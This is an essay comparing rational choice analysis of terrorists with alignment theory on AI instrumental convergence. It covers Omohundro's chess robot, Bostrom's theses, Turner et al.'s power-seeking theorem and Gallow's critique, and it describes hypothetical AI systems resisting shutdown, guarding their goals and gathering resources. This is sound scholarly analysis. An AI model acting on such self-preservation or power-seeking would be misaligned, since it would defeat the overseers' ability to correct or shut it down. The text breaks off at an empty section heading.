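# Can rational choice models predict agents whose goals look alien or fanatical?

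## The question and the two bodies of research behind it

Rational choice models predict behaviour by assuming that an agent picks the option it believes will best serve its preferences. Economists apply them to shoppers and firms, whose aims are easy to guess. It is less clear whether they work for agents with extreme ends, meaning final goals that observers find bizarre or that the agent ranks above almost everything else.

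The answer matters to two fields that have had little contact. Researchers who study terrorism have argued for about fifty years over how far militants' actions are calculated. Researchers who study the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) often assume that a capable system with a strange goal would still choose sensible means, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. If they are right, an observer can predict much of what such a system will do without sharing its goal or understanding why anything would have it.

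### How the model works

The standard form of the model is expected utility theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* treats the expected utility of an act $A$ as a sum over everything that might come of it:

$$EU(A) = p_1 u_1 + p_2 u_2 + \dots + p_n u_n$$

An act $A$ has $n$ possible outcomes. Outcome $i$ has probability $p_i$ if the agent does $A$, and its utility $u_i$ is a number for how strongly the agent prefers it. The act's total is the sum of each outcome's probability times its utility, and the rule is to choose the act with the highest total.

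The encyclopedia's example is a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Being dry but burdened with an umbrella is worth 5 to her, being wet is worth 0, and being dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella gives her 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it gives her 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 on average, so she takes it.

The prediction depends on both the chance of rain and the value of each outcome. If the chance of rain falls to 40%, leaving the umbrella is worth 6, so she leaves it. She also leaves it if the chance stays at 60% but the umbrella is heavier, so that carrying it is worth only 3. The encyclopedia adds a less obvious case, in which the three outcomes are worth 4, 2 and 8, in the same order as before. She still likes free hands best and a soaking least, but at a 60% chance of rain, leaving the umbrella is now worth 4.4 and carrying it is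 worth 4. To predict a risky choice, an observer therefore needs to know the strength of someone's preferences as well as their order. That strength is hard to find out about a stranger, and harder still about a stranger with an extreme goal.

The arithmetic works even if the goal isn't sensible. A walker who wants to get soaked and dislikes carrying things will leave the umbrella at home whatever the forecast, and an observer who finds her wish absurd can predict this as easily as anyone. The goal doesn't have to be selfish either. The encyclopedia gives the example of a parent who would rather die than let a child die. Likewise, an attacker is not irrational just because he expects to be killed.

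The walker wants to be dry for its own sake, and she wants the umbrella only because it keeps her dry. Dryness is her final goal, and having the umbrella is an instrumental goal. Researchers rely on this distinction when they apply the model to extremists and machines. They hope that instrumental goals remain predictable when final goals look alien.

Philosophers mostly discuss expected utility as a theory of how people *should* choose. Using it to predict how they *do* choose is a separate step, with a mixed record. A companion entry on rival theories in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2022) notes that typical people do not conform to it. A predictive model can still be useful despite some of these departures, because it does not have to describe how people think as long as its forecasts are right often enough.

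### Two meanings of "fanatic"

In ordinary speech, a fanatic is someone with a fierce and rigid commitment. Philosophers including Locke, Hume and Kant analysed fanaticism as unwavering devotion to an ideal that the fanatic refuses to examine critically and believes has some sanction beyond reason. Katsafanas (2019), in *Fanaticism and Sacred Values*, objects that a peaceful and tolerant person could fit this description. On his account, the fanatic holds sacred values, values a person refuses to trade for money or other material gain. The fanatic needs to treat these values as unconditional to hold their identity together, feels that the values are threatened when others do not accept them, and identifies with a group that shares them.

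Decision theorists use "fanaticism" to mean something else. Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, defines it as the claim that for any probability above zero and any modest value $v$, there is some finite value $V$ so large that a chance of $V$ at that probability is better than $v$ for certain. In Wilkinson's example, a donor can give $2,000 to one of two charities. One would certainly prevent one death from malaria with the money. The other funds speculative physics that has perhaps a 1 in 10<sup>100</sup> chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the far future. A donor who maximises expected value, with no upper limit on value, picks the physics. Wilkinson thinks this verdict is more defensible than it looks, because the ways of avoiding it also have odd consequences.

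The decision-theoretic fanatic is extremely sensitive to odds and stakes, and would drop one cause for another as soon as the calculation favoured it. The ordinary fanatic may refuse to weigh odds and stakes at all. An offer or threat that moves one may have no effect on the other, so it matters which kind is meant when someone says an AI system might be "fanatical".

### From illness to strategy in terrorism research

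Scholars do not agree on a definition of terrorism, but Sarma, Carthy and Cox report some consensus on two elements in *Mental disorder, psychological problems and terrorist behaviour* (2022). These are actual or threatened violence meant to terrify an audience, and an intention to bring about change in line with the attacker's world-view. In *The Causes of Terrorism* (1981), the political scientist Martha Crenshaw uses a narrower definition, confined to premeditated, symbolic violence by conspiratorial organisations against governments. She sets aside violence that is spontaneous or that aims mainly at physical destruction.

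Studies repeatedly failed to find that personality disorders or other mental illnesses drove people into violent groups, a popular explanation in the 1970s and 1980s. Members of groups such as the Provisional IRA in Northern Ireland and the Basque separatists of ETA appeared about as mentally healthy as everybody else. Crenshaw had already concluded from limited data that the outstanding common characteristic of terrorists was "their normality". A psychiatrist who examined four members of West Germany's Red Army Faction before their trial found them intelligent, even humorous, with no sign of psychosis or neurosis.

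Later estimates mostly support this, but the evidence is weak. Sarma and colleagues pooled 18 studies and estimated that 17.4% of people in terrorist samples had been diagnosed with a mental disorder at some point in their lives, compared with a benchmark of about 29% for the general population. They rated every study they reviewed as having a high risk of bias. Many relied on press and court reports, which can easily miss a diagnosis. Rates may also be higher among people who attack alone. In one European sample of lone attackers, 37% showed some indication of mental illness. *There and back again*, by Gill and Corner, describes four decades of research that moved through four paradigms without steady improvement.

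Explanations based on strategy replaced those based on illness. In 1978 the economist William Landes applied an economic model of crime to aircraft hijacking, treating the hijacker as someone who weighs the risk of arrest and punishment. Three years later Crenshaw proposed treating the terrorist organisation as "a basically rational actor" that turns to terrorism because it judges it politically useful. An impatient group that is weak compared with the state may see terrorism as cheap and simple, and as a quick way to get attention. Organisations also filter their members. Boris Savinkov, who led the Combat Organization of Russia's Socialist-Revolutionary party, tried to discourage a recruit he suspected of wanting adventure by explaining that the work was mostly months of dull surveillance. Such selection may make a group more calculating than the people who want to join it.

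This approach grew into the strategic model of terrorism. Abrahms (2008), in *What Terrorists Really Want*, summarises it as the view that people resort to terrorism when they expect it to bring greater net political gains than other forms of protest. Abrahms disputes this, arguing that terrorists are rational people who mostly want close ties with one another. Crenshaw always hedged her own version, describing terrorism as neither an automatic reaction to conditions nor a purely calculated strategy.

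The evidence on mental illness undermines one explanation of terrorism, but it does not establish the strategic explanation. People can plan well or badly whether or not they have a mental illness.

### From goals to means in alignment research

An AI agent is a software system that acts with some autonomy. Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, uses a definition from the 1990s under which an agent operates on its own, interacts with others, reacts to its surroundings and takes initiative. A misaligned AI has goals or behaviour that differ from what its developers and users intend, and alignment research is the attempt to prevent or correct this.

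Research on advanced AI came to rational choice by a different route. Terrorism researchers had real agents to study and argued about what those agents wanted. When Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom wrote about advanced AI in the late 2000s and early 2010s, the systems they had in mind did not exist, so there was no behaviour to explain and nobody could say what such a system would want. They started instead from a capable agent with a goal and worked out how it would behave. They argued that survival and resources would be useful for almost *any* goal, a claim known as instrumental convergence.

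Some AI agents now break rules, but that does not show that they have the kind of goal the theory assumes. Campedelli calls artificial agents' behaviour "deviant" when it departs from technical, social or normative expectations, even if no formal rule forbids it. Two trading agents that collude to distort prices would count, whatever their internal workings. Similarly, a deviant AI agent here means one that departs from its instructions or rules, whether or not it has a stable goal of its own.

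### Four assumptions

To get from an extreme end to a prediction about behaviour, the model needs four things to be roughly true.

1. *The goal is stable and drives action.* The utilities must stay much the same from one decision to the next, and the agent's acts must flow from them, rather than from habit, mood or the wording of its latest instruction.
2. *Beliefs are accurate enough.* The probabilities in the formula are usually the agent's own. Crenshaw (1985), in *Ideological and Psychological Factors in International Terrorism*, argues that terrorist organisations act on a subjective interpretation of the world, which they filter through their beliefs and memories. A group convinced that the masses are about to rise can choose quite consistently and still do something that no well-informed observer would have expected.
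3. *The agent ranks its options by their chance of success.* Some acts appeal for other reasons, such as revenge or duty. The French anarchists of the 1890s had an elaborate philosophy, but Crenshaw finds them much less sure how attacking the bourgeoisie would bring about freedom.
4. *Behaviour changes when costs change.* This is the heavier umbrella. Governments count on it when they screen passengers or lengthen sentences, and anyone who hopes to deter an AI agent counts on it too.

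An agent can satisfy some of these assumptions and fail others, so "are terrorists rational?" is a poor question as it stands. The economist Bryan Caplan (2006), in *Terrorism*, similarly separates three things people mean by irrationality: not responding to incentives, departing from narrow self-interest, and holding systematically mistaken expectations. Indifference to incentives would break the fourth assumption, and mistaken expectations would break the second. Departing from self-interest breaks none of them, because utilities can be entirely selfless. Caplan judges that active terrorists arguably stray from self-interest and from accurate expectations, while the typical sympathiser is close to the textbook economic actor.

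The first assumption is risky because an observer who infers an agent's goal from its past behaviour can make almost any behaviour look rational. For example, a bombing that sets back a group's political cause looks rational if the observer decides that the group really wanted comradeship. That explanation may be true, but it helps with prediction only if the observer specifies the goal beforehand and then checks it against what the agent does next.

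### Why extremists, and where the comparison is weak

Ordinary criminals are a poor test of these assumptions because most of them want money, as nearly everyone does. Violent extremists are a better test because many have goals that outsiders find absurd or absolute. They also plan in secret against opponents who are trying to stop them, and governments have repeatedly changed the penalties and obstacles they face, sometimes abruptly enough for researchers to measure the response. No other human group combines these features with so long a record.

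Still, AI systems differ from extremists in ways that bear on each assumption. Developers shape an AI system's dispositions by training and can retrain it. Training may produce a stable goal, a loose bundle of habits, or a tendency to do whatever its evaluator scores highly. Anyone with the right files can also copy a system, so destroying one copy need not resemble killing or imprisoning a person, and threatening to do so may have little effect. An AI system also need not share human fear, loyalty or anger. It might therefore fit the rational choice model better than extremists do if anger or devotion to comrades makes them miscalculate, but worse if fear is what makes them respond to punishment.

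But developers train language models on enormous amounts of human writing, and the models may pick up some human patterns from it. Campedelli leaves open whether machines will simply mimic humans, and whether theories of crime built for humans will be enough to explain what machines do.

The human record has its own problems. It mostly concerns groups, while much of the worry about AI concerns single systems, although developers increasingly run agents in teams. It also overrepresents famous cases. Crenshaw drew mainly on the best-known and best-documented campaigns, such as those of the Irish Republican Army and Algeria's National Liberation Front, and presented them as illustrations rather than tests. Groups that fell apart after one botched attack leave much less to study. A researcher who counts only premeditated violence with a political message also excludes many of the people least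 likely to calculate, so some of the rationality in the record comes from how the researcher defined the cases.

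## What rational choice predicts for an agent with an extreme goal

Caplan distinguishes three senses of irrationality. Typical terrorist sympathisers show little of any of them, and active terrorists arguably show two. Caplan is more confident about suicide attackers, who probably depart from narrow self-interest and misjudge what their attacks will bring about.

In the Palestinian territories, far more people sympathised with attacks than carried them out. Harrison (2006), in *An Economist Looks at Suicide Terrorism*, cites a survey of 1,348 people in the West Bank and Gaza in December 2001, in which 82% supported attacks on Israeli targets. One database lists 102 suicide attacks in Israel between November 2000 and November 2003. Militant factions choose among volunteers, so the number of attacks understates how many people were willing, but Harrison finds no mass volunteering. Most people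 who approved of the attacks left others to carry them out, as a self-interested person would.

An attacker can be selfless and badly informed and still respond to incentives. Caplan concludes that deterrence remains viable, and that attackers' mistaken expectations also give governments more scope for persuasion and appeasement. How much deterrence can achieve depends on how heavily the agent weighs the cause against everything else, which the three senses don't measure.

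### A worked example

Suppose an agent is considering an attack, or any other forbidden act. Doing nothing is worth 0. The act is worth

$$\text{payoff} = wq - pc$$

where $w$ is the weight the agent puts on the cause, $q$ is the chance that the act succeeds, $p$ is the chance of capture and $c$ is how bad capture would be for the agent. The agent acts if the payoff is above 0. This is the umbrella calculation again, with success and capture in place of dryness and free hands.

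In this example, a casual supporter of the cause has $w = 10$ and a committed one has $w = 1000$. The numbers are arbitrary, but the size of $w$ relative to $c$ matters. At the start, $q$ is 0.5 and $c$ is 10. The chance of capture is 0.4 throughout.

| Situation | Casual agent ($w = 10$) | Committed agent ($w = 1000$) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5 − 4 = 1 | 500 − 4 = 496 |
| Cost of capture doubles to 20 | 5 − 8 = −3 | 500 − 8 = 492 |
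| Chance of success falls to 0.1 | 1 − 4 = −3 | 100 − 4 = 96 |
| Another method offers a 0.3 chance | 3 − 4 = −1 | 300 − 4 = 296 |

Doubling the cost of capture is deterrence by punishment, which means discouraging an act by threatening a penalty afterwards. It stops the casual agent but makes almost no difference to the committed one. An agent stops when $c$ rises above $wq/p$, which is 12.5 for the casual agent and 1,250 for the committed agent. Few governments have a punishment a hundred times worse than the one they already use.

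Deterrence by denial means cutting a method's chance of success. The casual agent then gives up, because neither the obstructed method nor the alternative is worth the risk. The committed agent switches to the alternative, which is worth 296 to it, compared with 96 for the obstructed method. Researchers call this switch substitution and have looked for it in records of attacks on airlines and embassies.

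Denial has a limited effect here. If the committed agent had no other method, it would keep using the obstructed one unless the chance of success fell below 0.004. An extreme goal therefore makes it hard for either kind of deterrence to change *whether* the agent acts. But its choice of *how* to act still depends on how likely each method is to succeed, if anything more strongly. For one extra percentage point of success, the casual agent would accept a rise in the cost of capture from 10 to 10.25, and the committed agent would accept a rise from 10 to 35. An observer who knows which methods work, and which of them the committed agent knows about, can predict a good deal about what it will do next.

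Suicide attacks are an extreme case of sacrificing more to succeed. Harrison points out that it is hard to make an attacker safer without also making the victims safer, and that an attacker who accepts certain death avoids this problem. By one count Harrison cites, suicide attacks made up 3% of terrorist incidents between 1980 and 2001 but caused almost half of the deaths, excluding September 11. A leader who cares mainly about $q$ therefore has a reason to favour them.

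The formula doesn't account for the fact that a prisoner can't try again, which gives a committed agent another reason to fear capture. Suppose a safer method has a 0.4 chance of success and only a 0.1 chance of capture. In a single attempt, the committed agent prefers the riskier method, by 496 to 399. Now suppose that capture also forfeits a later attempt worth 500. The cost of capture rises from 10 to 510, and nearly all of it is the lost attempt. The riskier method is then worth 500 − 204 = 296 and the safer one 400 − 51 = 349, so the agent chooses the safer method.

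Other people can also influence the agent's own estimate of $q$, and Caplan's point about persuasion applies here. A casual agent who believes the chance of success is 0.5, when it is 0.1, will stop on learning the truth, while a committed agent will look for a better method or carry on anyway. Persuasion about the odds therefore works best on people who were not very committed.

A rational choice model that predicts only casual supporters may still be useful, because committed agents often depend on them for money and shelter. Schnellenbach's *Appeasing nihilists?* separates the decision to become an active terrorist from the decision to support one, and assumes that an attacker can do more harm when supporters contribute more. A government that can't deter the attacker might still lower the attacker's chance of success by discouraging the supporters.

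### Corner solutions and supreme values

The worked example treats an extreme goal as an ordinary preference with a very large weight. Some economists think extremists are different in kind, and they have proposed other models.

Wintrobe (2001), in *Can Suicide Bombers Be Rational?*, starts from the premise that most people want both autonomy, meaning independence of thought, and solidarity, meaning a feeling of belonging. People get solidarity from a group partly by adopting the beliefs it expects of them. Nearly everyone trades some autonomy for solidarity in this way, and small trades don't have strange results. Wintrobe's examples include economists who share their profession's assumptions about human nature.

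Large trades do, because they change the person making them. If a member has autonomy $a$ and solidarity $s$, Wintrobe writes the member's utility as

$$U = \frac{s}{a+s}\,U_L(s) + \frac{a}{a+s}\,U_i(a,s)$$

where $U_L$ is the leader's utility and $U_i$ is the member's own. A member with three units of autonomy and one of solidarity gives the leader's preferences a weight of one quarter. With one unit of autonomy and three of solidarity, the weight is three quarters. Normally people want less of something the more they have of it. Here the leader's growing influence offsets that, since the leader wants as much solidarity as possible, and some members trade away all their autonomy. Economists call this a corner solution, because the choice sits at the very edge of what is possible. If the leader wants such a member to die for the group, the member will do it. Wintrobe insists that this person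 is extreme but not irrational, because they still have consistent preferences and act on them.

People at a corner keep making the same choice as the tradeoff worsens, until it worsens enough that they change abruptly. In a simplified example, someone values a unit of solidarity three times as much as a unit of autonomy. They will trade away all their autonomy if each unit of solidarity requires one or two units of autonomy, but none of it if each requires four. Wintrobe argues that threats, prosecutions and assassinations may likewise have no effect on a member at the corner until they become severe enough to cause an abrupt change. Meanwhile, they may push less committed members closer to the group by giving it an external enemy.

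The model is less helpful for predicting what such a member will do. A member who has fully adopted the leader's values will attack if and only if the leader orders it, so an observer has to predict the leader. Wintrobe says that the model explains why people obey, and he only speculates about where leaders who demand such sacrifices come from. In a later book, Wintrobe (2006) also tries to explain leaders' tactics, again assuming that extremists choose the best means to their ends.

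The economist Peter Bernholz puts no limit on the weight of the cause. *Summary* (Bernholz, 2017), the last chapter of a book on totalitarianism and terrorism, describes ideologies with "supreme values", which contain aims "lexicographically preferred to all other ends". A lexicographic ranking works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. An agent with a supreme value compares options by how well they serve that value, and considers money, comfort or survival only to break a tie. Such an agent would prefer a 31% chance of success followed by execution to a 30% chance followed by a comfortable retirement, and no bribe or punishment could make up for the one-point difference.

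A lexicographic ranking is a cleaner picture of a fanatic than a large $w$, but the two are difficult to tell apart, because for any finite list of options, some large enough $w$ produces the same choices. Schnellenbach argues that a lexicographic ranking is unnecessary even to explain suicide attacks. Someone who wants to harm an enemy but also cares about income can, in principle, be bought off. But the price may be enormous, and the choice is all or nothing, because terrorism and an ordinary career are usually incompatible. Slightly better wages at home will then have no effect, just as they would have none on someone with a supreme value. The two models' predictions differ only for very large rewards and punishments, which governments seldom try.

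If a duty literally matters more than life, it is also puzzling that a believer spends anything on food. One of two answers in Congleton (2020), *Governance by True Believers*, is that staying alive may serve the duty. A believer whose only aim is to please a god with as many prayers as possible must eat and sleep to pray, and has reason to support organisations that get other people to pray too. This believer values food, sleep and the organisations only as means to that aim.

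Congleton's other answer is that a duty may be bounded, meaning that a finite amount of time and money will fulfil it. A believer who owes several short prayers a day can say them and then have dinner. In Congleton's model, believers fulfil their duties in order of rank and spend what is left over much as anyone else would. Prices affect what they buy for dinner but not whether they pray. In an emergency, the same duty may require everything they have, so a long record of ordinary behaviour is not enough to predict what a believer would do then.

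An absolute goal can also lead to moderate policies. Congleton argues that rulers whose supreme duties are expensive may tolerate people of other beliefs if tolerance leaves more resources for those duties. He notes that Bernholz proposed lexicographic preferences but used ordinary functions with trade-offs in the final chapters of the 2017 book.

The historical evidence for Bernholz's theory is thin. Murariu (2019) complains in the review *Peter Bernholz, Totalitarianism, Terrorism and Supreme Values* that the book's case studies, which run from the Mongol Empire to the Islamic Republic of Iran, are far too brief. Murariu also doubts that "totalitarian" fits the Mongols, who were well known for their policies of tolerance. Nannestad (2021) argues in *Salem with and without witches, and also Geneva and Berlin* that supreme values are necessary for authoritarian or totalitarian rule but not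 sufficient. Wintrobe makes a similar point about individuals, noting that someone with no autonomy left might be a missionary or a mystic. An observer can't predict violence well from the strength of a commitment without also knowing what the commitment requires.

### Could any behaviour count against the model?

A common objection to all these models is that they predict nothing, because some utility function fits any behaviour. This is correct if the model places no restrictions on what the agent can value. For any sequence of acts, however bizarre, we can assign a utility of 1 to performing exactly that sequence and 0 to everything else, and an agent who performs it then maximises utility. Even inconsistent choices can be made to fit. If someone picks tea over coffee, coffee over juice and juice over tea, an observer can suppose that she values tea differently when juice is the alternative.

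Economists who write about terrorism sometimes come close to doing this. They notice that attacks rarely achieve what the attackers say they want, and they look for a goal that would make the attacks sensible:

- Schnellenbach argues that a rational member of Palestinian Islamic Jihad can't seriously expect terrorism to abolish Israel, and reads the stated aim as a justification for a taste for destruction.
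- Harrison observes that terrorism has not united Ireland or won the Basques a homeland, and infers that leaders want what they do get, which is an unresolved conflict that increases their faction's power.
- Wintrobe explains individual attackers by their desire for solidarity.

Any of these might be right, but an attack that fails to achieve its stated aim is weak evidence of a hidden aim, because the attackers may have misjudged the odds or had no better option.

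Harrison goes further for individual attackers, suggesting that they trade their lives for an identity that death makes more valuable. A parent who runs into a burning house to save a child makes a similar trade, since staying outside would mean living on as someone who had not been a loving parent. Some attackers may well see themselves this way. But this account makes suicide a form of self-interest, and it is hard to think of any act that would not count as self-interested under so broad a definition. Caplan's verdict on suicide attackers is informative only because Caplan uses the narrower definition.

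The rival goals lead to different predictions if a researcher picks one before looking at the evidence. People who want destruction for its own sake should keep attacking after they win a political concession. A faction that wants power should be most violent when a rival is gaining supporters, and should try to wreck a peace deal that excludes it. Members who want company should leave when their friends do, even if the cause is succeeding.

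To make the model falsifiable, a researcher has to fix several things in advance. The goal should come from evidence other than the behaviour in question. Schnellenbach partly does this by citing Islamic Jihad's internal charter. Surveys might help estimate the goal's weight. Rigoli (2022), in *Political Extremism and a Generalized Propensity to Discriminate Among Values*, proposes a parameter for how sharply a person ranks some values above others, and tests whether it is higher among political extremists than among moderates. Utility has to attach to outcomes and not to the act itself, or a researcher could explain any act by a taste for it. It also has to stay the same across decisions. The researcher also needs an independent estimate of the agent's options and beliefs, or they could excuse any failed prediction by saying the agent must have thought the act would work.

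With these restrictions, the model can be wrong. If $p$ is 0.4 and $q$ is 0.5 in the formula, an agent that attacks when $c$ is 20 but not when it is 100 must have a $w$ between 16 and 80. If $c$ then falls to 10 and $q$ to 0.04, with no other method available, attacking is worthwhile only if $w$ is above 100, so the agent should stop. If it attacks anyway, knowing the odds, the model has failed for this agent, and a researcher who raises $w$ to 150 to explain the attack is no longer testing the model.

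This procedure is hard to apply to the most extreme agents, because we may never see them back down. Each attack under a heavier penalty then shows only that $w$ is larger than anyone had thought, so defiance alone cannot refute the model. Their choice of method still could. If $w$ is at least 1,000, an agent that keeps using a method with a 0.1 chance of success, when it knows of an equally affordable one with a 0.3 chance and a similar risk of capture, is not maximising anything like the payoff above. Atran (2017) argues from research on sacred values that "devoted actors" do behave in ways "dissociated from likely risks or rewards". If that extends to how they choose their methods, giving the cause a larger weight will not correct the model's prediction.

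## Why AI systems with strange goals are expected to seek power

Observers can predict a committed agent's methods more easily when they know its goal, but they might not know a future AI system's goal. Omohundro and Bostrom argued that observers could still predict some of its methods, because a few means are useful for almost any goal.

### The chess robot

The example in Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a lecture from March 2008, is a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Omohundro counts as intelligent any system that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, whatever the goal and however engineers built the system. The argument that such a robot would protect itself has four steps:

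1. The robot judges each possible future by how much chess it plays there.
2. If someone switches it off, it plays no more chess, so it ranks those futures very low.
3. If it can foresee this and prevent it, it will try to.
4. None of this depends on chess, so a machine that calculates digits of pi would do the same.

The robot has a reason to survive because survival helps it achieve its goal, even if it doesn't fear death or value its own existence.

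The argument assumes that the robot chooses consistently. Omohundro expects this because inconsistency wastes resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever and never be better off. A machine that could rewrite its own software would look for such flaws and remove them, until it behaved like the rational agent of economics textbooks.

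### Bostrom's list

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, so a brilliant system might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain things would improve an agent's chances for a wide range of final goals, in a wide range of situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists five, most of them with exceptions:

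- *Self-preservation.* An agent that still exists next year can work on its goal next year. This applies only if the goal extends into the future, and software that can copy itself may not care about any particular copy.
- *Keeping its goals unchanged.* If someone tried to make the chess robot value checkers too, it would resist, according to *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), because it would end up playing less chess. But an agent might change its goals to make a promise or threat believable, and a very poor one might accept payment to promote a marketer's products.
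- *Cognitive enhancement.* Better reasoning leads to better decisions, but it takes time and effort, and an agent with reliable advisers may not need it. The larva of the sea squirt swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for good, and then digests part of its own brain.
- *Better technology.* An agent with better tools gets more of what it wants from the same inputs, unless developing the tools costs more than they are worth.
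- *Resources.* Matter, energy and computing power can serve almost any project. Even an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could use more resources to check, again and again, that it really has 32.

Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives". Bostrom finds the word misleading because it suggests an inner urge, whereas people with very different aims benefit from filing a tax return without having a drive to file one. He also argues that the thesis lets an observer expect a very capable agent to seek resources, but not foresee how, since the agent may think of methods that no human has considered. An agent may also leave resources alone if they are hard to get or if equally powerful rivals already hold them.

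### The power-seeking theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tried to replace the informal argument with a proof. They study an idealised agent from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn to collect reward. The agent's actions move it between a finite number of states, and a reward function assigns each state a number. An optimal policy is a rule for acting that collects as much reward as possible. Turner and colleagues ask which actions are optimal for *most* reward functions.

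A small example illustrates the main idea. An agent in a corridor can either shut down or go through a door to a room from which it can reach three other end states, A, B and C. It stays forever in whichever end state it enters. Because it cares about its average reward over an unlimited future, what happens on the way doesn't matter, and it heads for the end state it ranks highest.

There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to rank the four end states without ties. Shutdown comes first in six of them. In the other 18, or three quarters, the agent's favourite state is beyond the door, so it avoids shutdown. It does so even in the six rankings where shutdown comes second, ahead of two of the states beyond the door.

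With $n$ end states beyond the door, the share becomes $n/(n+1)$. Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Pac-Man with its usual scoring removed. A player about to meet a ghost can die at once or stay alive and reach thousands of other outcomes, so most reward functions favour staying alive.

The proof works by swapping rewards. If a ranking puts shutdown first, swapping shutdown with A puts A first, so the agent goes through the door. Swapping shutdown with B or C has the same effect, so each of the six rankings that favour shutdown has three counterparts that favour the door. Turner and colleagues prove similar inequalities for far more complicated environments, as long as the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one.

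The paper defines the power of a position as the reward an agent could obtain from there, averaged over possible reward functions. If each end state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, shutdown gives 0.5 on average. The room beyond the door gives 0.75, because the agent can pick the best of three end states. But this definition doesn't guarantee that optimal agents seek power. In another example, one route keeps three end states within reach and the other keeps only two of them. The first route leads to a position with more power (0.75 against 0.67), but it is a detour for an agent that wants one of the two shared end states, so only a third of reward functions favour it.

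### What the three quarters depends on

The figure of three quarters assumes that every ranking is equally likely. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be much likelier than others, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. The same corridor gives very different answers under other assumptions:

| Assumption | Chance that the agent goes through the door |
|---|---|
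| All four end states are equally likely to rank first | 3/4 |
| Shutdown is 3 times as likely to rank first as each of the others | 3/6 = 1/2 |
| Shutdown is 27 times as likely to rank first as each of the others | 3/30 = 1/10 |
| The agent cares only about the next state it enters | 1/2 |
| Ten harmless end states replace shutdown, and all 13 are equally likely to rank first | 3/13, or about 1/4 |

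In the second and third rows, developers have had some success training the agent to accept shutdown. The theorem still holds, because three quarters of the *possible* rankings favour the door, but training has made most of those rankings unlikely. In the fourth row, an impatient agent compares only two states, shutdown and the room just beyond the door.

The last row adapts an objection from *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), which replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can never leave and where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either developers can solve the problem by telling agents about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same. In the second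 case, the number of states on each side is little evidence of what an agent will choose.

A defender could answer that futures in which an agent keeps running differ in more ways than futures in which it has stopped. That is plausible, but it is a claim about which differences an agent's goals are likely to depend on, and counting states doesn't establish it.

Turner and colleagues also note that their results are limited to agents that act optimally in a finite world they can observe completely, whereas systems that learn in complicated environments rarely act optimally. They caution that the results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

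### Gallow on the size of the bias

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also starts from random goals, but finds much less reason for worry. Gallow imagines Sia, a superintelligent and perfectly rational agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. If she faces a single choice between two acts, she is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other, even if one of them would gain her resources or save her life. This is because every set of desires that favours the first act has an equally likely counterpart that favours the second by the same margin.

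This is consistent with the three-quarters figure, because going through the door leads to a further choice, which lets the agent take the best of three outcomes. Gallow confirms that Sia is biased towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose there are five prizes, and she can either take today's, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. Today's prize is her favourite one time in five, so she waits four times in five.

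But having more choices doesn't necessarily make an agent safer. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which has a one-in-six chance of killing her. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Only one plan takes the safe option immediately, while many begin with a round of roulette, so a Sia with randomly drawn goals will probably play. Similarly, killing everyone might leave her with fewer choices, because other agents give her decisions to make.

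Gallow finds two more biases. The first is towards acts that leave less to chance. If an act has possible outcomes with probabilities $P_1, P_2, \dots$, and Sia's desires follow a bell curve, the spread of its expected utility across possible Sias is proportional to

$$\sqrt{P_1^2 + P_2^2 + \dots}$$

This is 1 for an act with a certain outcome and 0.5 for an act with four equally likely outcomes. An uncertain act averages good outcomes with bad ones, so it is seldom the best option or the worst. The effect can be small. In Gallow's example with three acts, Sia's chances of choosing each are about 38%, 33% and 29%. Gallow sees no reason to think that gathering resources leaves less to chance than the alternatives. Cognitive enhancement may leave more to chance, because Sia can't foresee what she would choose once she became cleverer.

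Sia's last bias is towards keeping her desires, as Bostrom predicted. Suppose she can keep her desires and then choose between $a$ and $b$, or adopt new desires that will make her choose $a$. Keeping them lets her pick the better of two outcomes instead of limiting her to one. If the values she assigns to the three possible outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times in three.

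*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper in the journal *Philosophical Studies*, denies that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. The paper argues that an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, and so isn't failing to pursue a goal it has. One reply to the paper on the forum LessWrong is that useful AI systems will plausibly judge the whole future by their present values. For such a system, letting its values change is an ordinary choice with a predictably bad result. The disagreement depends on whether an agent cares now about what happens after the change, and rationality alone doesn't determine that.

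Gallow stresses that one choice can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People asked for a number between one and a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone chooses either. Accumulating resources can also get in the way of a goal. If Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to accumulate resources would only delay the delivery.

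This model may understate the biases because Gallow lets Sia have desires about the acts themselves, reasoning that real decisions are detailed enough for an agent to care about anything in them. Almost any behaviour then fits some set of desires, so assuming only that Sia's desires are drawn at random predicts little about what she will do. Training, however, does not select desires at random. Gallow accepts this limit and calls for empirical work on what desires, if any, future systems are likely to have.

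### Which option gives more power?

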